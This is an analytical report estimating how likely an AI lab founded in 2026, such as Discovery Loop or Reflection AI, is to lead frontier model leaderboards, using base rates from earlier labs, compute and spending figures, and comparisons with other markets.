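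Both companies are also only about a year old, and Anthropic had no public model at that age, so it is too early to count them as failures. Their unusual aims are no reason to count them as promising either, since companies with such aims can miss the frontier just as easily as those with familiar ones.

### Companies founded in 2026

Discovery Loop's founders are well suited to repeat Anthropic's early history. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started the company in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all longtime Google researchers. Dean and Vinyals were among Gemini's technical leaders. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first round, compared with $124 million for Anthropic. Its investors included Radical and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

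*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), which announced the funding, describes Discovery Loop's goal as AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. The company has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean also writes that its staff are at least ten times as productive per person as staff elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. According to HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), the company disclosed no valuation and little about what it will sell.

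FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use other companies' frontier models more than it builds its own. In that case it would resemble Poetiq, which directed Google's model through puzzles, and would not count as an entrant. However, Dean's reference to "our models" suggests that the company trains or adapts some. A company that automates machine-learning research could also apply its methods to a general model later. Discovery Loop is the best-known AI company founded in 2026 and has the right people to compete for first place, but it has not announced that it wants to.

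It has also had only four months. It would reach first place in July 2028 at xAI's pace, or in October 2029 at Anthropic's. To lead by the end of 2027, it would have to get there about seven months faster than xAI did.

At least one other company with general ambitions appears to have been founded after 2025. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and started Core Automation, which Radical lists among companies developing models that keep learning after their initial training. Recursive, which works on models that improve themselves, seems to have started around the turn of the year, so whether it counts depends on its exact founding date. A chart that Thinking Machines published in November includes a model called Recursive Flint, which may come from this company, though the chart does not name the maker. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so it would be far from the overall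 lead in any case.

A search based on publicity and funding can easily miss a serious contender. DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's money and needed no outside investors, so a list of the best-funded start-ups at the end of 2023 would have left it out. It tied for first place a little over a year later. Radical's tally of billion-dollar rounds covers only North America and Europe. A Chinese company founded in 2026 with a wealthy parent could be further along than any company named here without having announced anything.

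## Calculating a base rate

The base rate depends on which companies are counted. A company counts here if it started between 2019 and 2023, trained its own general-purpose language model, and had at least $100 million from investors or equivalent backing from a parent company.

Ideally, the rule would have been set before anyone knew which companies had succeeded. The next best option is to choose round numbers and check how much the answer changes under different rules. The 2023 cut-off gives every company about three years to succeed. The money requirement excludes start-ups that never had a realistic chance. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all met it before they first came top of any leaderboard, so none of them qualifies only because of money that followed its success.

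Twenty-one companies appear to qualify: Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, the eleven companies that have not led, and six others. Those six are Stability AI (better known for images), Upstage (from South Korea), Writer (which sells to businesses), Imbue (which worked on agents), StepFun (from Shanghai), and Liquid AI (which makes small, efficient models).

| Company | Founded | Best overall rank found | Years counted |
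|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | 6th (Arena, April 2024) | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | not known | 5.5 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 12th (ECI, April 2026) | 7.5 |
| Stability AI | 2019 | 427th (Arena, November 2026) | 5 |
| Upstage | 2020 | not known | 6 |
| Writer | 2020 | not known | 6.5 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 1st (ECI, February 2024) | 3 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | not known | 3 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | 8th (Intelligence Index, June 2026) | 5 |
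| Imbue | 2021 | not known | 3 |
| Inflection | 2022 | not known | 2 |
| Adept | 2022 | not known | 2.5 |
| Reka | 2022 | 306th (Arena, November 2026) | 4.5 |
| xAI | 2023 | 1st (Arena, February 2025) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 2nd (ECI, January 2025) | 3.5 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | 3rd (Intelligence Index, July 2026) | 3.5 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 3rd (ECI, February 2024) | 3.5 |
| 01.AI | 2023 | 6th (Arena, October 2024) | 1.5 |
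| Baichuan | 2023 | not known | 2 |
| StepFun | 2023 | 229th (Arena, November 2026) | 3.5 |
| Liquid AI | 2023 | not known | 3.5 |

The last column gives the time from a company's founding until it took first place, broke up or gave up on large general models. For companies still competing, the count stops at December 2026. Times are rounded to the nearest half year, and some exit dates are approximate.

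The ranks are for single models and come from surviving standings, so some companies probably ranked higher for a time. The ranks from November 2026 are especially low because they compare old models with new ones. Claude 3 Opus led the Arena leaderboard in March 2024 but is 268th on the November 2026 list. The MiniMax figure comes from a copy of the Intelligence Index in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

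Each model's ECI rank is based on how many earlier models outscore it in Epoch AI's July 2026 data. By that count, only OpenAI's o1 was ahead of DeepSeek's R1 when R1 came out, and only two versions of GPT-4 were ahead of Mistral Large. So Mistral's claim to be second only to GPT-4 was fair, at least when the model was released. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 ranked 12th on ECI. It was 14th on Arena a day after its release, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

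### The base rate for one company

Two of the 21 companies, Anthropic and xAI, have held first place alone on an overall leaderboard. xAI qualifies through both Grok 3, which led Arena for two weeks, and Grok 4. In July 2025 Grok 4 was first on the Intelligence Index, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

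Two out of 21 is 9.5%. With so few cases, though, the raw share can be badly off, and it goes most obviously wrong when nobody has succeeded yet. Zero out of 21 would give a probability of exactly zero, which three or four years of failures can't justify. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to the record. With k successes among n companies, the estimate becomes

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

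For two successes in 21, this is 2.5/22, or about 11%. For none in 21 it would be 0.5/22, or about 2%.

The same method (statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 27%. The interval is very wide because the sample has only 21 companies. Two winners would not be very surprising if the true rate were 3% or 25%. At 3%, a group of this size would produce two or more winners 13% of the time, and at 25%, it would produce two or fewer 7% of the time.

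Changing the rule also changes the answer.

| What counts | Successes | Companies | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place alone on an overall leaderboard | 2 | 21 | 11% |
| First place on the ECI only | 1 | 21 | 7% |
| First or tied for first on any major ranking | 4 | 21 | 20% |
| In the top three on an overall leaderboard | 5 | 21 | 25% |
| First overall, without the six added companies | 2 | 15 | 16% |
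| First overall, if 19 more companies qualify | 2 | 40 | 6% |
| First overall, with founding dates from 2015 | 3 | 23 | 15% |

"Any major ranking" here means any board for general-purpose models that Arena, Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis runs, with ties and style control allowed. This looser rule counts DeepSeek, for R1's three-way tie, and Moonshot, for front-end code. Its Kimi K3 also came first on a test of automation tasks, with 53%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 95% interval under this rule is 7% to 39%. Counting Mistral's tie for code suggestions would bring the total to five successes and the rate to 25%, but would leave the word "major" with very little meaning.

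The last row adds OpenAI, a success, and AI21 Labs, which has never led. Starting the list in 2019 leaves out OpenAI, the most successful newcomer. But OpenAI started when nobody was selling large language models, so it is the worst match for a company founded in 2026.

The row with 40 companies deserves more attention, because the list of 21 has probably missed some failures. Some cases are also borderline. Poolside and Magic had the money but specialised in code, and Sakana AI, in Tokyo, largely combined other people's models. The list probably isn't missing as many as 19 companies, but any missed failures can only lower the rate, so 11% is more likely to be too high than too low.

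Getting close to the top is much more common than reaching it. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six companies in Arena's top tier, and three of them (Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek) are among the 21. xAI ranked second among companies, eight points behind Anthropic. In July, six companies had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, including Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). However, companies can drop out of the top group quickly. By September, the ten highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's listing all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

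### Companies that have not had time

The list excludes the newest companies. Counting the six best-known neolabs as failures would cut the base rate from 11% to 9%, and counting all of the 40 or so in Radical Ventures' tally would cut it to 4%.

This would be a mistake, as the same calculation at the end of 2023 shows. All 21 companies existed by then and none had led, so the corrected base rate was 2%. Two months later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which went on to take the lead. The calculation would also have counted xAI, then less than a year old, as a failure 14 months before it reached first place.

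A fairer method counts the time each company has spent competing, so a company that started six months ago contributes half a company-year. The 21 companies have competed for a total of 83.5 company-years and taken two first places. Adding the same half-success gives a rate of 2.5/83.5, or 3% a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 8%.

Including young companies no longer distorts the result, because each year without a win counts against them as only one year. The six neolabs have about 9.5 company-years between them, and including them lowers the yearly rate only from 3.0% to 2.7%.

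At 3% a year, a company founded in January 2026 would have about a 6% chance of leading by the end of 2027 and a 14% chance by the end of 2030. Both figures assume that it keeps trying. Eight of the 21 companies stopped, four times as many as took the lead. According to FutureSearch (2026), acquisition could permanently end Reflection's and Ineffable's attempts. If companies keep dropping out at the past rate of just under 10% a year, the chance of leading by the end of 2030 falls from 14% to 11%.

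A constant rate is also wrong for the first two years, because a new company has to hire people, get chips and train several models before it can lead. Of the 21 companies, only xAI led within two years of its founding, which gives a corrected rate of 7%, close to the 6% above. But only a company founded at the beginning of 2026 has a full two years before the end of 2027. Discovery Loop, which started in August 2026, will be about 16 months old by then, and none of the 21 had led by that age. The formula still gives 2%, but all of that comes from the added half-success, so the evidence can't distinguish 2% from 0.2%.

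The outcome is also still open for some of the older companies. Eleven of the 21 have neither led nor dropped out. Between August and October 2026, Arena added new models from Mistral, Z.ai, Upstage, MiniMax and StepFun to one or more of its boards. If Moonshot took first place overall next month, there would be three successes in 21 and the base rate would rise from 11% to 16%. Because one result can change the estimate this much, it should be rounded to a whole percentage.

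### From one company to any of ten

Suppose that ten companies founded after 2025 meet the same conditions, which is plausible because eight of the 21 date from 2023 alone. If 40 companies belong on the list, the rate is 6%. At that rate, and assuming the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company leads is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. At 11% each, it is 70%.

The 70% estimate is too high partly because it treats the 11% rate as known. The true rate could be 3% or 20%, and whatever it is, it applies to all ten companies. The chance that at least one succeeds is 26% if the rate is 3% and 89% if it is 20%. Averaging over the plausible rates, weighted by how well each fits the record of two in 21, gives 63%. The average is below 70% because a higher rate can't raise the chance much once success is nearly certain, so high rates add less than low rates take away.

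Shared causes matter more, because the ten companies would all buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire from the same labs and try to catch the same leading models. Radical Ventures thinks the real constraint on neolabs is guaranteed computing capacity over several years rather than money.

To illustrate the possible size of the effect, we can assume a 50% chance that latecomers are shut out, in which case none of the ten succeeds. Otherwise each has a 23% chance, which keeps the average for one company at 11%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.77^10), or 46%, compared with 70% for independent companies. The 50% is invented, but any risk of this kind lowers the figure.

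There is a way to avoid guessing at the link between companies, which is to count founding years. The 21 companies fall into five groups:

| Founded | Companies | Later led an overall leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | none |
| 2020 | 2 | none |
| 2021 | 4 | Anthropic |
| 2022 | 3 | none |
| 2023 | 8 | xAI |

Two of the five founding years produced a leader. The corrected rate is 2.5/6, or a 42% chance that at least one company founded in a given year succeeds. This rate already reflects anything that companies founded in the same year had in common, so it doesn't require assuming that their outcomes were independent. But it rests on only five cases, and its 95% interval runs from 9% to 79%. Each year's companies also had at least three years to become leaders, so the rate is a weak guide to what will happen by the end of 2027.

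All of these figures depend on a newcomer in 2026 facing the conditions of 2019 to 2023, but competing now costs far more. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, the year before it first led, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026). The score needed to lead has also risen. GPT-4, the model Anthropic had to beat, scores 122 on the ECI, while the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's chart of the index.

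If these changes have halved each company's chance to a little under 6%, ten independent companies would have a 44% chance of producing a leader. Adding a 50% risk that latecomers are shut out would lower that to 35%. Neither adjustment is based on measurement, and 21 cases are too few to rule out that costs have cut the odds by a factor of ten rather than two.

Newcomers can now raise far more money. By Radical's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and neolabs raised about seven times that in a single year. So there are more attempts, and many start with more money than Anthropic had. But incumbents' spending has grown too, and a newcomer needs enough computing power to compete with its current rivals. The base rate from 2019 to 2023 is therefore better treated as an upper estimate for one newcomer than as a neutral starting point.

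### Contests and markets outside AI

The example that best supports newcomers is DeepMind's win at CASP in 2018, the first time it entered. CASP is a contest, held every two years since 1994, in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind came first out of 98 groups, some of which had worked on the problem for decades. Its AlphaFold system made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next group did so for three.

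DeepMind's striking win at CASP is a single case, and calculating a base rate would also require counting the first-time groups that entered over the years and lost, which are largely forgotten. DeepMind was new to the contest, but it was eight years old, had been owned by Google since 2014, and had far more computing power than the university groups it beat. A neolab founded in 2026 has less computing power than its rivals. The CASP result is good evidence that a better method can beat established groups on the first attempt, and fairly good evidence that a rich incumbent can win in a new field. It provides little evidence on whether a start-up can beat rich incumbents at what they already do best.

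Studies of ordinary markets have larger samples. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They used historical records instead of asking surviving companies, because survivors tend to describe themselves as the pioneers. Almost half of the true pioneers had failed, and pioneers still led in only 11% of the categories. The companies that became early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

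So companies that entered late could still win, which is encouraging for entrants. But the 11% is the share of pioneers that kept the lead, and its resemblance to the base rate for AI companies is a coincidence. A rough comparable figure from the study is one in ten, the average brand's chance of leading a category of about ten brands. That figure reflects the size of the categories, not whether entering late helps. Many of the late winners were also large companies moving in from another business, as Google did in AI, rather than new firms. And market share depends on shops, advertising and habit, which don't affect benchmark scores.

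The economist John Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007) examines how long leaders stay in front, using market shares from 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years. Leading firms tended to keep their position for a long time. This finding applies poorly to AI leaderboards, where the lead on the ECI passed from one company to another ten times in three and a half years. A model can lose its lead on the day a rival releases a better one, whereas a manufacturer still has its factories and customers the following year.

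AI resembles Sutton's industries more in who holds the lead than in how long each lead lasts. Three companies have shared first place on the ECI since March 2023, and they have the customers and revenue to pay for the next model. If this comparison holds, newcomers will find it easier to take first place for a few weeks than to join the small group that regularly regains it.

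## What it costs to compete: computing power and money

The three companies that have led the ECI also had the most computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

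| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google may actually have had more compute than OpenAI, since their estimated ranges overlap almost completely. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other uses. Within this group, more compute does not guarantee a higher rank. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI but led Arena for much of the following spring.

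### What the incumbents spend

OpenAI reports its computing capacity in terms of electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. A newcomer that acquired all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023, about 103,000 H100-equivalents, would have had 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

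Costs have grown at a similar pace. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from press reports of cloud spending collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | nearly $40 billion a year (rate in the third quarter) |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the $50 billion figure for OpenAI to testimony by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

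Both companies plan to spend far more. In February OpenAI gave investors a long-run compute target of $600 billion, and by July it had raised it to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These plans can change, as OpenAI's did within five months, so spending in 2026 is a better measure of what a newcomer faces now.

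Customers pay for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth had slowed and it was losing money again (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue does not cover its costs either, and the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

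A new company would not have to match all of this spending, because without customers it needs hardly any inference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, spending roughly $8 billion on research compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. SSI's roughly $8 billion could have paid for a year of OpenAI's research compute at 2025 levels. If OpenAI still devotes half its compute to research, the same money would cover less than four months of its research compute in 2026.

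The five leading labs in the first table probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI. They had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, which would put the five labs' share at 38%, and 12 million if it takes six, which would put it at 51%. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%.

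An entrant could in principle rent a lot of compute, though other businesses already use most of it and the labs' share is growing. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that such rapid growth could last that long, because chip production would have to speed up enormously.

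### Why the price of one training run is misleading

Published costs of AI models usually cover only the final training run, which produces the model customers use. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 is an example. Such figures leave out the cost of earlier work, in which a company tests ideas on small models, generates training data, and trains models it never releases.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two amounts for three companies. They took the spending on research compute for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents that both companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong, and used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. For the Chinese companies' final runs, they started from the number of arithmetic operations that each released model needed:

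cost = operations / (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. A chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 25% utilisation, completes about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour (3,600 seconds). Training a hypothetical model that needs 3 × 10^24 operations would therefore take about 3.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

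| Company | Period | Research compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 10% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 23% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12% |

For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about nine more on other research computing, Z.ai about seven and MiniMax a little over three. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, excluding salaries, but final runs accounted for only about $500 million of that, so an investor who counted only those runs would have greatly underestimated the cost of matching OpenAI.

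MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02. It accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost, and that estimate could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. That figure is probably a little too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

A company that follows the leaders might expect to skip many experiments, since it can see which ideas worked. Denain and Wu thought followers would therefore put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Any saving should shrink as a company nears first place, because it has to find improvements that nobody else has shown to work.

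### What the new companies can afford

Reflection AI has disclosed more about its computing than other neolabs. Since July 2026 it has rented Nvidia GB300 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $150 million a month, under a deal that runs through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The companies did not say how many chips the deal covers, but the price can be roughly estimated from SpaceX's other leases.

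Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,850 per chip (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). At that price, Reflection's $150 million would rent about 39,000 chips for a month.

A server uses about 1.94 kilowatts of power for each GB300 chip. Networking and other computer equipment add about 14%, and cooling and electrical losses can add another 40% on top of that, for a total of 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Reflection's 39,000 chips would draw about 0.12 gigawatts.

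This estimate is probably the upper end of the range. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or about $8,360 per chip per month. At that price, Reflection would get only 18,000 chips and 0.06 gigawatts. Anthropic's price is lower partly because its hardware is older. According to Wccftech, its lease includes all of Colossus 1, where most of the chips were H100s and H200s, while Colossus 2 has newer ones. FutureSearch puts Reflection's total at 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts, including a second contract.

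Even 0.12 gigawatts is small compared with the capacity of the incumbents' sites. The Colossus complex, where Reflection is a tenant, has about one gigawatt. Project Rainier, the Amazon campus in Indiana built mainly for Anthropic, had more than 0.6 gigawatts of computer equipment in late 2025, not counting cooling. On the same basis, Reflection has at most about 0.09 gigawatts, or one-seventh as much.

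Epoch AI counts a chip of this generation as about two and a half H100s, so 39,000 of them equal almost 100,000 H100s. OpenAI had about that much computing power at the end of 2023, and the first part of Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3, was about the same size. A well-funded start-up can now rent the computing power that was enough for first place in early 2025. But that is less than 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has expanded since.

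Reflection may also struggle to keep paying for computing power. The SpaceX lease costs $6.3 billion over its full term, while Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July it also agreed to buy $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius. Reflection would have to raise or earn more money to keep both contracts.

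Reflection's compute has not yet produced a leading model. In the company's own tests, Beam, which it unveiled on 5 October, performed about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. But Reflection had been paying for its SpaceX chips for only three months, so its next model will be a better test of what it can build with them.

The other five neolabs have disclosed much less.

| Company | Money raised | What it has disclosed about compute |
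|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | Google Cloud became its main supplier in April 2025; amounts not disclosed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | at least $2 billion | Plans with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of new chips |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Google is an investor and cloud partner; amounts not disclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | No amounts disclosed |
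| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | No amounts disclosed |

Thinking Machines' plan for a gigawatt of computing power is the only one here on the scale of an incumbent's site. A data centre of that size costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Thinking Machines is known to have raised only $2 billion, so someone else would have to own most of the site or lend the money for it.

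According to FutureSearch, Google will reportedly supply Discovery Loop's computing for at least the first year, but neither company has said how much. If Discovery Loop rented GB300 chips at $3 an hour, a typical price, each would cost about $26,000 a year. The company's entire $1.2 billion would rent about 46,000 for one year, slightly more than Reflection has, and leave nothing for salaries.

### Rented chips

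Having to rent hardware is not in itself a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting also saves a start-up the years it can take to build a data centre. Reflection, for example, got chips that were already running.

Start-ups have to bid against the incumbents for computing power. At $3 per chip-hour, a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A large block of chips that is available soon can cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year. Google's lease from SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour, nearly four times the ordinary price. Google called the lease bridge capacity, needed to meet rising demand from business customers, according to The Next Web.

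Incumbents can afford such prices because they resell the compute as AI services. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of GB300 chips. An entrant without customers has to pay with investors' money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, more than Reflection has ever raised. Anthropic could bear the expense, though it helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

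The price of computing power also changes quickly. The cost of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for AI models' output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing only three- to fourfold. By December the shortage seemed to be easing, with The Information reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Cheaper chips would help entrants more than incumbents if entrants are the ones short of money, but incumbents could also buy more of them.

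After the first three months, either Reflection or SpaceX can cancel the leases with 90 days' notice. At the full price, Reflection is therefore committed to about $900 million (six months' rent) rather than the whole $6.3 billion, and it can stop if its attempt at a frontier model gives poor results.

But SpaceX can cancel too. It could take the chips back for its own competing model, Grok, or rent them to someone who pays more. Anthropic and Google also have 90-day clauses, but both have other large sources of compute, while Reflection's only other known contract is the much smaller one with Nebius. Three months may be long enough to finish a training run, but the research that leads to the next model takes longer. This supports Radical Ventures' view that neolabs lack guaranteed multi-year capacity more than they lack money.

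### Suppliers that invest

Chip makers have become important investors in new AI companies. Nvidia has invested in SSI and put $800 million into Reflection, which pays SpaceX to use Nvidia chips. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Nvidia is therefore on both sides of the deal.

This makes entry easier, because Nvidia gains a customer and depends less on a few very large buyers, even if the start-up never leads a ranking. But the amounts are modest for this industry. Nvidia's $800 million would pay Reflection's SpaceX rent for just over five months.

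Incumbents get the same kind of help on a larger scale. AMD, Nvidia's rival, plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supply it with two gigawatts of chips from the first half of 2027, according to Forkast. Lenders also favour established companies. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's data centres, and lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. At the time of the first announcement, in November 2025, Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders were therefore willing to bet on growth, but Anthropic already had billions of dollars in sales, which a company founded in 2026 would not have.

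Cloud companies play a similar role. Google supplies SSI and has invested in Discovery Loop, although it is also competing for first place. Support from a rival need not hold a start-up back, as Google's early investment in Anthropic showed. But a start-up whose main supplier is also a rival could lose access to computing power when it becomes a threat.

### Meta's recovery

Meta is a test case for what a new team can do with an incumbent's computing power. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, cut the company's lag on the ECI from about 19 months to less than five. Meta already owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was renting, though it used a large part of that to select advertisements and posts on Facebook and Instagram.

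Meta began rebuilding its AI research in 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered leading researchers enormous pay and promised them as much compute as any competitor had. Fortune (2026) reported that the changes caused turmoil among staff.

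Meta's new lab was nine months old when it released Muse Spark, its first model. Artificial Analysis (*Muse Spark*, 2026) gave the model 52 points on the Intelligence Index, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's previous release, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 18.

Muse Spark was weaker at long practical tasks. On a test of real office work, it scored 1,427 points, while GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. *Life After Llama* also noted that the model fell short in coding. These skills count increasingly toward the ECI and the Intelligence Index, and Meta has not led either. It did better on Arena, where it ranked second in November, about 17 months after the lab opened.

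Meta's history before 2025 shows that a company can have a huge amount of compute and still fall far behind. Its later recovery shows that a new team with that much compute can get close to the top in nine months, faster than Anthropic or xAI did. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the team, because Meta also moved more of its chips to frontier research at about the same time. The new lab also inherited engineers, data and working data centres that a start-up would have to find for itself.

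No company founded in 2026 is known to have anything close to the estimated one million H100-equivalents that Meta's lab had at the end of 2025. Matching that would take about 390,000 GB300 chips. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $10 billion a year, so Discovery Loop's entire first funding round would pay for six weeks. At the highest price SemiAnalysis gives for large blocks of chips at short notice, they would cost more than $40 billion a year.

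## Whether a latecomer can catch up with less computing power

A company that can't match the leaders' computing power could try to use its own more efficiently. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) considers whether that could be enough for a company with about a tenth of a leader's compute. Some competitors have even less. Reflection, for example, has at most about one-seventeenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

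The essay describes three ways to narrow such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the latecomer more than the leader. If a new technique halves the compute that both companies need, the latecomer can build a better model than before, but the leader still has ten times as much compute.

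### Inventing better methods

Scarce compute gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to compress a model's memory of the text it has read, which makes the model cheaper to run. It also simplified reinforcement learning by having its model answer the same question several times and rewarding the answers that score above the group's average, so it does not have to train a second model as a judge. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run wastes less computing power.

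But inventing methods takes compute too. A technique that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers have to test promising ideas at several sizes. Some techniques also save more compute in larger models. The transformer is one of them, so it helped the companies with the most chips most.

Epoch AI adds that the leaders probably have the best researchers, partly because they pay more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. This advantage matters less against the neolabs, whose founders came from the leading companies and can offer high salaries and shares. But the neolabs need to run experiments as much as any other company does.

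Large companies also have the stronger record of inventing new methods. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed a huge amount of compute, but they worked at the companies that had it. Epoch AI therefore thinks the next big method is more likely to come from a company with a lot of compute. That seems right, though three inventions are a small sample.

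### Copying the leaders' methods

Knowledge spreads from the leading companies through papers, gossip and staff who change jobs. Even just hearing that a method works helps other companies, because they can then put people and chips into it with less risk of wasting them.

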